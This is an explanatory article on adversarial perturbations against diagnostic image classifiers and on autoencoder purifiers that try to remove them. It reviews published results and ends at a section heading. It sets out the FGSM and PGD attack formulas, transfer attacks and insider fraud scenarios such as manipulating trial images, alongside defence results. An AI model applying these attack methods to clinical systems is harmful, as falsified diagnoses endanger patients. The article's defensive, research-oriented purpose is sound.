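# Autoencoder purification of adversarial perturbations in diagnostic images: how it works and how much clinical accuracy it recovers

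## How do FGSM and PGD make a diagnostic classifier fail?

Image classifiers based on neural networks can detect disease in X-rays, scans, retinal photographs and pictures of skin. Since 2013 researchers have known that an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberately computed change to an image, can make such a network give a wrong answer while the image looks the same to a person. One proposed defence, autoencoder purification, places an autoencoder in front of the classifier. An autoencoder is a network that turns an image into a code and rebuilds the image from that code. The rebuilt image should keep the anatomy but not the perturbation. Whether this works depends on what the perturbation consists of. Medical experiments mostly compute it with the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, or Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which became the standard stronger attack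 after 2017.

### The loss and its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 of them, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network turns this list into one raw score per diagnosis. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The diagnosis with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

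Training requires a measure of how wrong that answer is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. If an X-ray shows pneumonia, the loss is 0.11 when the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gives a probability of 0.1.

The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises when each number used to compute it increases slightly. Developers train a network by computing the gradient with respect to its weights, which are internal multipliers, and using it to adjust them until the loss is low. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

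### FGSM, and why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, L the loss for the correct diagnosis and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels. Epsilon (ε) is the most any pixel may change. The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to +1 or −1, so a pixel changes by the full ε even if its gradient is almost zero. The perturbation therefore covers the whole image, both lung and background.

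Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why this does so much damage. The model multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the products to get a score. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every product increases, and the score rises by ε × (average absolute weight) × (number of pixels).

In a greyscale image with 50,176 pixels, an average weight size of 0.001 and ε = 2/255 (two steps on a 256-step grey scale), the average pixel shifts the score by less than 0.00001, but all the pixels together shift it by about 0.39. If the score is the log-odds of disease, as in logistic regression, this raises a probability of 45% to about 55% and reverses the diagnosis. A colour image of the same size has three values per pixel, so the shift triples to about 1.18.

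Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the contributions of individual pixels mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.001 and each pixel is randomly brightened or darkened by ε, the classifier's output typically shifts by ε × 0.001 × √50,176, or about 0.0018. The attack shifts it 224 times as far while changing each pixel by the same amount.

An experiment on medical images supports this. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) shuffled the values of perturbations that had lowered a classifier's performance to random positions in the image, which destroys the pattern but keeps the amount of change the same. They measured performance by AUROC, where 1 means perfect separation of sick from healthy and 0.5 means chance. On retinal photographs, the classifiers scored 0.86 without an attack,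 0.44 under FGSM and 0.85 with the same perturbation shuffled. At larger values of ε, the shuffled FGSM noise also began to lower performance on the retinal images, so some of the damage there came from general corruption of the image.

For a linear model, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within ε does more harm. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Many diagnostic networks, however, are piecewise linear. They divide the space of possible images into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its FGSM version tends to cross many of these regions, more than a line in a random direction does. The sum above therefore helps explain why inputs with many pixels are fragile,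 but it is a poor predictor of how far a deep network's score will move. FGSM has a related weakness, because the slopes it uses from the original image may no longer be accurate partway through the step.

### PGD

PGD takes small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the attack that a robust network has to withstand. One step is:

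xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π clips it to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.010 and α = 0.004. Three upward steps would take it to 0.512, so the projection clips it to 0.510. If the slope has changed sign by the fourth step, the pixel moves back down to 0.506, a correction that FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

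PGD usually starts from a random point within ε of the image, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times on each of several images of digits and everyday objects. The runs on each image ended at many different perturbations but reached nearly the same loss. This led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss, and they called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". This remains a conjecture, and the evidence for it comes from non-medical images.

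The strength of a PGD attack depends partly on its step size and number of steps, which vary between studies. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used 20 steps of ε/10, so a pixel can move 2ε in total, enough to cross its whole allowed range. In a study of brain MRI, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, also tried a step of ε divided by the number of steps. A pixel can then move only ε in total, so if it starts at random on one side of its original value, it cannot reach the opposite edge of the range. Two experiments that both report "PGD at ε = 0.03" may therefore have used attacks of rather different strength.

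### The scales of ε

Published values of ε vary widely, partly because authors measure pixels on different scales. On a scale of 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Other authors count in grey levels. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes ε from 2 to 32, which is 0.008 to 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale. Bortsova and colleagues rescaled their images to between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so their main setting of 0.02 equals 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 grey levels.

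Results at the smallest and largest values of ε deserve suspicion. At ε = 0.001, no pixel changes by more than about a quarter of a grey level on an 8-bit scale. If the original pixels were whole grey levels, saving the attacked image in 8 bits rounds them back to their original values and removes the attack without any defence. In a 12-bit file, which has 4,096 levels, the same change is about four levels and survives. At ε = 0.4, a pixel can change by 102 grey levels out of 255, so a defence that fails there has failed against an attack that a radiographer would plainly see.

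A large ε can be reasonable for some images. Goodfellow and colleagues defended 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, about 64 grey levels, because their digits were essentially ink or no ink and people could still read them. That defence does not carry over to the many radiological findings that are faint differences of grey. Visibility also varies between types of medical image. At 0.01 on the same scale, Bortsova and colleagues could see a subtle pattern on chest X-rays, while retinal photographs and tissue slides looked almost unchanged. They relied on their own eyes and recommended a blinded study with medical experts.

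### What the attacker knows, and who the attacker might be

A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute its exact gradient. A black-box attacker lacks this access and usually uses a transfer attack, which involves training another network (the surrogate) for the same task, computing the perturbation on it, and using the result against the target.

An attacker may or may not also know about the purifier. In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier alone, and the purifier is applied afterwards. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker computes it against the purifier and classifier together. An attack described as "white-box" may be either, since an attacker can have full access to the classifier and still ignore the purifier. Attacks can also steer an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, as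 Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) do in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) argued that medicine is unusually vulnerable to attack because payments depend on diagnoses. Bortsova and colleagues describe how a provider paid per treatment could create findings that justify a procedure or referral, and how a company could bias the images in a trial of its own drug or device. These people already work within the healthcare system and have legitimate access to the images.

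Outside attackers must first breach a system, which is sometimes easy. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. They add that DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, was developed before cybersecurity was a concern and has serious security gaps.

Where an attacker alters the image affects how hard the attack is and whether a purifier can counter it. An image typically goes from the scanner to an archive, then through software that crops, resizes and rescales it, and then into the network. Most experiments assume that the attacker can alter the final numbers, just before the classifier. Tampering with the stored file is harder because the perturbation must survive rounding, resizing and any compression on the way. A purifier can act only on changes made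 before the image reaches it. An intruder who controls the machine that runs the classifier can insert the perturbation after the purifier, or edit the diagnosis directly.

### How easily medical classifiers fail

The best-known early measurement comes from Ma and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, for three yes-or-no tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin images. Their attacks were white-box, with no defence in place. At ε = 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on the retinal images and chest X-rays and 0.43% on the skin images. Random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced two-way task, but the attack made these classifiers give the wrong answer for almost every image.

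FGSM did more damage as the number of possible diagnoses grew. With ε at 0.3/255, it reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to 16.26% with two possible labels, 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four. PGD reduced it to less than 1% in every case. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round away changes this small, so this result applies to an attacker who can feed unrounded values to the network.

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which they say often need more than 8/255. The comparison is uneven because the figure for natural images refers to targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer, out of 1,000 classes in the case of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. The medical attacks could produce any wrong answer, and with two classes there is only one. For ordinary FGSM on ImageNet, *Threat of Adversarial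 Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* quotes error rates of 63 to 69% with ε from 2 to 32 grey levels, so networks for natural images also fail on most pictures after a change of two grey levels. The medical networks still did worse at a smaller ε, but the gap is much narrower than eightfold.

Ma and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that medical images are full of biological texture, and gradient maps showed large sensitive areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They considered this only a partial explanation because some natural images are also richly textured. They put more weight on the size of the networks. A model designed for a thousand kinds of object is far larger than a two-way diagnosis requires, and the loss rose extremely steeply around their medical images. Both arguments rest largely on plots for selected images.

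They also found that a detector trained on the classifier's internal features could distinguish attacked from unattacked images with an AUROC above 0.98. This is encouraging for defences that look for something foreign in the image, but these perturbations were not designed to evade a detector.

Later work has repeated the basic finding on other models. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked three published diagnostic models, for skin, retina and chest X-ray images, and found all of them vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) compared five architectures on 660 skin-lesion test images at ε = 4/255.

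| Images and network | Source | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, ResNet-50 | Ma and colleagues | 1/255 | 91.03% | 1.15% | 0.00% |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | Ma and colleagues | 1/255 | 93.99% | 1.90% | 0.00% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | Ma and colleagues | 1/255 | 87.62% | 29.98% | 0.43% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | Neethunath and colleagues | 4/255 | 88.94% | 65.00% | 0.91% |
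| Skin, ConvNeXt | Neethunath and colleagues | 4/255 | 87.73% | 61.67% | 15.15% |

(The two studies may not mean quite the same thing by ε. Ma and colleagues scaled their images from −1 to 1, and if their ε applies on that scale, 1/255 is half a grey level.)

The skin results show that FGSM alone can be misleading. At 4/255 it left the newer ResNet-50 with 65% accuracy, which might look like partial robustness, but PGD with the same per-pixel limit left 0.91%. ConvNeXt, a more recent design, kept the most accuracy of the five but still lost most of it. These are single training runs on one dataset, so small differences between architectures mean little, but a fall from 89% to 1% is too large to dismiss for that reason. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports a comparable collapse in models that answer questions about medical images in words, with accuracy under PGD of roughly 25 to 26% after ordinary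 fine-tuning.

Small size alone clearly does not protect a network from FGSM and PGD. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four models with fewer than a million parameters, trained from scratch on seven sets of medical images with 50 examples per class. Under everyday damage such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, their main model, ZACH-ViT, kept 92% of its clean performance. Averaged over ε from 1/255 to 8/255, it kept 23% under FGSM and 18% under PGD. The most resistant of the four kept about 30%, but its clean performance was lower on most of the datasets. This suggests that oversized networks are not the main cause of failure, although with so few training images even these networks may be large for their task.

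All of this assumes a white-box attacker. Bortsova and colleagues considered that unrealistic for hospital systems and studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker cannot even query the target. They used two architectures and three kinds of image, and varied what the surrogate and target had in common. Pretraining, the common practice of starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, stood out as a factor. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over FGSM and PGD, when the surrogate and target were trained on the same medical images.

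| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target trained from scratch, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both from scratch, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both from scratch, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

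On retinal images, the transfer attack did about as much damage as a white-box attack when both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. The effect of shared pretraining was weaker on chest X-rays and reversed on tissue images, where pretraining had not improved clean performance. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the more a network retains of what it learned from ImageNet, the closer its decision boundaries are to those of other pretrained networks, and the better attacks transfer between them.

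The attack was weaker when the surrogate and the target were trained on different data. For retinal classifiers trained from scratch with the same architecture, the target's AUROC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 when the surrogate was trained on images from other patients, and to 0.75 when it was also trained on half as many images. Replying to Ma and colleagues, Bortsova and colleagues argued from such results that medical systems may not be so easy to attack, because perturbations made without access to the target became visible before they became highly effective.

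A hospital with little data of its own may need pretraining to get an accurate classifier, but pretraining can also make the classifier easier to attack. When the target classifier had only a tenth of the development data, pretraining raised its retinal AUROC from 0.61 to 0.88. Adversarial images made with a pretrained surrogate of the same architecture, trained on other patients, then lowered it to 0.13.

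In brain MRI experiments by Deem and colleagues, FGSM perturbations also transferred better between similar networks. At ε = 0.03 (about eight grey levels), perturbations generated on one family of networks lowered the accuracy of a model from another family by 2 to 7 percentage points. Between closely related networks, the loss reached about 32 points on images reduced from 512 to 160 pixels a side.

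## How can an autoencoder remove a perturbation?

An autoencoder can undo the damage done by FGSM and PGD if it reconstructs the image without their small coordinated changes but keeps the features that the diagnosis depends on. Developers can influence this mainly by choosing the training examples and limiting how much information the latent code can hold.

### From attacked image to diagnosis

Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Robust Image Classification*, built a typical purifier for two standard test collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing respectively. The attacked image enters as 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers. The encoder passes it through three convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image to map where patterns such as edges occur. Each layer also shrinks the maps. The encoder then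 joins the remaining values into one list, which further layers condense into the code.

The decoder does the reverse, expanding the code, arranging the values into small maps and enlarging them until they form an image again. A final function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The rebuilt image then goes to the classifier. Waghela and colleagues used a version of the standard network VGG-16, which they had trained on clean images and did not change afterwards. A hospital could therefore, in principle, put a purifier in front of a commercial model whose weights it cannot change.

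In this design, the decoder receives only the code that the encoder produces from the attacked image. Anything the encoder leaves out cannot reach the classifier, and the decoder replaces it with what was typical of its training images.

### What training teaches the autoencoder to remove

The usual training loss is the mean squared error between the rebuilt image x̂ and the clean image x, over n pixels:

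MSE = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

If every pixel is off by 0.05, the mean squared error is 0.0025. A perturbation with ε = 2/255 that came through intact would add only about 0.00006 to the loss of an otherwise perfect reconstruction. The loss therefore gives little weight to changes large enough to reverse a diagnosis, so some developers add losses based on the classifier's own features. With mean squared error alone, what the autoencoder learns to remove depends on the image pairs it trains on.

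The simplest way to train an autoencoder is to have it reproduce clean images. Training includes no perturbed images, and the loss is lowest when the output is a perfect copy of the input. An autoencoder that copies very well will also copy a perturbation. It will remove one only if its design makes perfect copying impossible and reproducing the training images did not require it to store that kind of detail.

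A denoising autoencoder receives an image with random noise and has to return the clean one, so copying is no longer the best strategy. The best linear denoiser shrinks each pattern in the image according to how much real images vary along it. If the patterns vary independently, the share it keeps is

s² / (s² + σ²)

where s is the standard deviation of real images along the pattern and σ that of the noise. Suppose σ is 0.025, about six grey levels. A pattern along which real images vary by 0.1 keeps 94% of its size, and one along which they vary by only 0.01 keeps 14%. The denoiser treats a perturbation in the same way, although it has never seen an attack. It removes most of a pattern that is rare in real images and passes a common one almost whole.

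The third regime trains the autoencoder to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones, so it can learn patterns specific to the attack. Mandal (2023), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, used this approach against FGSM and PGD attacks and left the VGG-16 classifier unchanged. The attacks were designed without taking the autoencoder into account.

| Images | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Purified accuracy |
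|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.60 | 99.01% | 26.48% | 92.09% |
| MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.15 | 99.22% | 4.18% | 94.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.60 | 91.22% | 14.17% | 73.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.15 | 92.06% | 29.42% | 72.91% |

These are large recoveries from very large perturbations (an ε of 0.60 is 153 grey levels), but Mandal acknowledges that the method assumes a specific attack, such as FGSM at exactly that ε. A purifier trained on one attack may do much worse against another.

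Waghela and colleagues used nearly the same design on the same data, so their results are only weakly independent confirmation. They also tested purification on unattacked images. On Fashion-MNIST, the purifier for PGD lowered accuracy on these images to 70.49%, from a clean accuracy that they give as 90.77% in one place and 96.03% in another. Purified accuracy was almost the same on images attacked at ε = 0.40 (70.24%), so nearly all the remaining loss came from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the images. On MNIST, the same kind of purifier did slightly better on mildly attacked images (93.42%) than on unattacked ones (92.03%), as one might expect if it had trained only on attacked images.

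In their Fashion-MNIST results, purified accuracy under FGSM rose from 65.58% at ε = 0.5 to 71.75% at ε = 0.9, which looks too good because the attack was much stronger. This may be because FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the pattern contains information about that label. An autoencoder trained on such patterns could use this information to reconstruct the right kind of garment. If so, part of the recovered accuracy would come from the perturbation and would disappear under an attack that left different patterns.

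### The manifold argument

The usual explanation of why purification should work starts from the fact that very few pixel combinations look like real images. Setting every pixel of a chest X-ray at random produces static, and no realistic number of attempts would produce ribs. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows, so they occupy a thin, possibly curved region of pixel space called a manifold. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the example of MNIST, where an autoencoder might learn a manifold of 10 or 50 dimensions inside a pixel space of 784 dimensions.

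Meng and Chen (2017) argued in *MagNet* that adversarial images very probably lie off this manifold. A classifier learns from images on the manifold, so its training does not constrain its outputs for images just off it. An autoencoder trained on real images should move an input to the nearest point on the manifold, where the classifier is reliable.

Suppose each image has only two pixels, and both are equally bright in every real image. On a graph with one pixel on each axis, all real images lie on the line in the direction (1,1). A code of one number is enough, because the encoder can store the average brightness and the decoder can write it into both pixels. This moves every input perpendicularly onto the line, which is called projection.

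If the clean image is (0.5, 0.5) and an attacker adds (0.1, −0.1), the image becomes (0.6, 0.4). The average is still 0.5, so the autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.5), removing the perturbation. If the attacker instead adds (0.1, 0.1), the image becomes (0.6, 0.6). The average is now 0.6, so the autoencoder returns (0.6, 0.6) and the perturbation remains. Even a better autoencoder couldn't detect this perturbation from the image alone, because (0.6, 0.6) is an ordinary image.

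The perturbation FGSM produces depends on the classifier. Suppose one classifier computes its score as 3 × first pixel − second pixel, another computes it as 3 × first pixel + second pixel, and the attacker wants a higher score. Against the first classifier, FGSM adds (0.1, −0.1), which raises the score from 1.0 to 1.4, and projection brings it back to 1.0. Against the second, FGSM adds (0.1, 0.1), which raises the score from 2.0 to 2.4, and projection leaves it at 2.4. On real images both scores rise with brightness, so with suitable thresholds the two classifiers would give identical diagnoses. They would therefore have the same clean accuracy, even though the purifier protects the first completely and the second not at all.

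The same holds for any number of pixels. A linear autoencoder trained with mean squared error on centred images learns the directions along which they vary most, up to the number its code can hold. These directions span a flat subspace. If P is the projection onto it, x a clean image within it and δ the perturbation, then

P(x + δ) = x + Pδ

The autoencoder removes only the part of the perturbation outside the learned subspace. The part inside, Pδ, goes on to the classifier.

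A subspace of 50 dimensions out of 784 retains on average only about 6% of random noise's squared length, or roughly a quarter of its length. It may retain more of an adversarial perturbation, because the perturbation follows the classifier's gradient and the classifier learned its weights from the same kind of images.

*MagNet* reports a comparison that is consistent with this explanation. The original perturbations had no prominent pattern, but the differences that remained after reconstruction had the shapes of the images themselves. The surviving part of a perturbation should look like this, although ordinary reconstruction errors around edges would look similar.

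Real images probably lie on a curved manifold, but it is nearly flat at the scale of a small perturbation, so the reasoning should carry over approximately. One gap is that training on clean images fixes the autoencoder's output only for clean images. Its output for an attacked image depends on how the network generalises, and may not be the nearest point on the manifold. Meng and Chen stated as an assumption that an autoencoder moves inputs closer to the manifold. They took their results as evidence for this, but admitted that the attacks they used might have been too weak.

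The other gap is that projecting an image onto the learned manifold cannot remove a perturbation that leaves the image on that manifold, such as (0.1, 0.1) in the two-pixel example. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that found such adversarial examples on the manifolds learned by image generators.

### What limits the code

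In the two-pixel example, the code has one number for two pixels, so the encoder must discard some information. Published purifiers are often much less restrictive. The MNIST autoencoder in *MagNet* halves the image's height and width and keeps three maps of 14 by 14 values, so its code has 588 numbers for 784 pixels. Li and colleagues' autoencoder halves the height and width twice but keeps 32 maps of 7 by 7 values, so its code has 1,568 numbers, twice as many as the image has pixels.

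If an autoencoder's code has at least as many numbers as the image has pixels, its size doesn't force any compression. The encoder could store every pixel value in the code and the decoder could copy the values back, which would give zero reconstruction error and leave any perturbation intact. Training may never find this solution, and the layers may make it hard to reach. If such an autoencoder does remove perturbations, the removal comes from its training or from some restriction other than code size.

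In *MagNet*, for example, the autoencoder for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, does not shrink the image. Its internal representation has three maps of 32 by 32 values, or 3,072 numbers, as many as the image itself. Meng and Chen trained it as a denoising autoencoder, with random noise of 0.025. Without the noise, it could have minimised the loss by copying its input.

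Pooling shrinks the maps, usually by replacing each two-by-two block of values with its average or maximum. Averaging removes a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε within a block, but leaves one that shifts all four pixels the same way. If the signs are random, a change of typically ε/2 remains. But a network that pools 32 maps can record a different aspect of the same block in each, so together the maps may preserve detail that any single map would lose.

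Mandal and Waghela and colleagues also add random noise to the code. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the codes of two images differ by 0.01, the decoder can barely distinguish them. Training then favours codes in which small differences do not matter, so a small perturbation should have less effect on the output. Unless something limits the code values, however, the network can make them all so large that the noise becomes negligible.

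A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a range of possible codes and draws one at random. A penalty in the loss keeps these ranges close to a standard bell curve. According to *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), this is meant to make nearby codes give similar images, so that rebuilding an image preserves the coarse content that determines its category and alters local details, including adversarial noise. This suits photographs of cats and lorries, but in a mammogram the local detail may be the calcification that the radiologist is looking for.

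Tight limits on the code also blur the image. Li and colleagues found that a narrow code lowered accuracy on images harder than digits, even without an attack. They switched to a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail directly from the encoder's layers to the matching layers of the decoder. These connections keep the image sharp, but they also let the perturbation bypass the code. A U-Net purifier therefore depends almost entirely on what it learned to remove in training.

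### MagNet and the first purifiers

Researchers used autoencoders for denoising before anyone used them against attacks. *Security Matters* names Gu and Rigazio as forerunners who used them to move inputs back towards normal examples. *MagNet*, which became the best-known version, needed no attacked images for training. It paired the purifier, which Meng and Chen called the reformer, with one or more detectors.

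A detector rebuilds the image and rejects the original if the two differ by more than a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of the clean digits in a validation set. *Security Matters* cautions that an input with a low reconstruction error is not necessarily close to the manifold. A second type of detector partly addresses this by comparing the classifier's probabilities before and after rebuilding. If rebuilding barely changes the image but changes the diagnosis, something is probably wrong with the input.

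Images that pass the detectors go through the reformer. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the detectors as filtering out statistically significant perturbations and the reformer as correcting the small ones that remain. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the defense was weaker against intermediate perturbations, which were too large for the reformer but too small for the detectors. Accuracy in this range still stayed above 80% against the attack studied most closely, an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner.

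On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.025, FGSM reduced accuracy to 46.0%, and an iterative version of FGSM, close to PGD, reduced it to 11.1%. *MagNet* raised accuracy to 99.9% in both cases, but Meng and Chen counted a rejected attack as a correct decision. The classifier scored only 90.6% on clean images, so unless the test left out images it already got wrong, perfect repair alone could not have reached 99.9%, and rejections must account for part of the score. In a clinic, someone would still have to diagnose the rejected images. On unattacked images, the whole system lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%.

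These attacks did not take the defence into account, and Carlini and Wagner soon defeated the system with attacks that did, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017).

Li and colleagues responded to such failures by training the autoencoder on attacked images. Throughout training, they computed new PGD attacks against the autoencoder and classifier together. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the autoencoder mainly on the classifier's loss instead of the pixel error. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a PGD attack computed without accounting for the autoencoder lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 1.6%, and the autoencoder restored it to 97.1%.

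On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack that did not account for the purifier lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 10.4%, and purification restored it to 62.8%. Accuracy on unattacked images was 63.5% after purification. As with Waghela and colleagues' clothing images, purification removed almost all of the perturbation's effect, but it also lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 26 percentage points.

### How much a plain autoencoder contributes

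These methods combine an autoencoder with other components, so it is hard to tell how much of their effect comes from the autoencoder. In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested an autoencoder with almost no additions. Its encoder had three convolutional layers and two pooling steps, with a matching decoder and a squared-error loss. All their white-box attacks were defence-aware. The table gives accuracy, with ε converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

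| Images | Attack | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 98.23% | 98.33% |
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 69.94% | 88.98% |
| MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.08 | 30.63% | 71.24% |
| MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.31 | 0.00% | 2.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 89.67% | 88.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 24.51% | 30.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 2.58% | 5.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.04 | 0.19% | 0.55% |

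The autoencoder helped considerably against moderate attacks on digits but hardly at all on photographs, roughly as the projection argument predicts. Digits vary in few ways, so an attacker limited to those variations needs a larger perturbation. Photographs vary in so many ways that an autoencoder that preserves them well also leaves an attacker many directions in which to perturb the image. Medical images differ from both, and these results don't show which they resemble more.

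The autoencoder did better against transfer attacks on photographs. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.04 from a surrogate with the same structure as the target, accuracy was 18.28% for the classifier alone and 44.91% for the classifier with the autoencoder.

Kim and colleagues proposed that an autoencoder is more robust because it learns without labels. Attacks exploit features tied to the diagnosis or category, and nothing in an autoencoder's training favours those features. To test this, they trained a digit classifier on features from an encoder also trained for reconstruction. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.08 rose from 28.78% to 39.86% as they raised the weight on reconstruction from 0 to 4, but larger weights reduced robustness overall. The gain was modest, and they ran this experiment only on MNIST. They also thought smaller gradients, which make an attack harder to compute, might explain part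 of the white-box gain on digits.

The basic design remains in use. In *Purifying Adversarial Examples Using an Autoencoder*, van Weezel, van Ree and colleagues (2025) use an autoencoder to restore each input before classification, a method they call Autoencoder-based Adversarial Purification (AAP). They report that it works across multiple datasets, attack methods and perturbation levels, with some limitations. In *Adversarial Defense via Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji pair an autoencoder with an anomaly detector, as *MagNet* does, to catch attacks that the autoencoder cannot purify.

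Other developers combine the autoencoder with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. When Kim and colleagues put their autoencoder in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, however, accuracy under attack fell. *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification* (2023) warns against simply stacking a purifier and a classifier, and proposes integrating them more closely using a variational autoencoder. *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* reports that adding an autoencoder's projection to adversarial training made models significantly more robust. Adversarial training requires retraining the classifier, whereas a hospital can add a purifier alone to a model it cannot change.

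## Which training objectives preserve what the classifier needs?

An autoencoder trained to minimize pixel error can remove most of a perturbation and still leave the classifier as wrong as before. The remainder may be too faint to see but can grow as it passes through the classifier's layers. Some developers therefore train the purifier on what the classifier computes from the rebuilt image. Others build the autoencoder into the classifier.

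### Small errors that grow

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared two purifiers on ImageNet photographs, a denoising autoencoder with a narrow code and a U-Net, whose extra connections carry fine detail past the code. They trained both to minimise the absolute pixel difference between the rebuilt image and the clean one. The attacks were FGSM and a four-step version of it, both generated without taking the purifier into account.

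At ε = 16/255, the U-Net cut the average pixel error by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164 on the study's scale. But the classifier got 13.8% of the purified images right, slightly fewer than the 14.4% it got right with no purifier. The narrow autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-Net (0.0360), but the classifier's accuracy was 36.7%.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal values for purified and clean images at each layer. On 30 attacked images, the small error left by the U-Net grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer it was close to the error for unpurified images. The error from random noise was much smaller at that layer. They called this growth error amplification, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes it as the weakness of conventional denoisers.

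Two reconstruction errors with the same pixel loss can affect the classifier differently. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, a change that matches the signs of the weights moves the score far more than random noise of the same size. Any adversarial perturbation left after purification is likely to match the weights, because the attacker computed it from the classifier's gradient. A deep network can then enlarge the error. If each of ten layers increased it by 30% relative to the signal, it would be almost 14 times as large at the end.

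### Training on the classifier's own features

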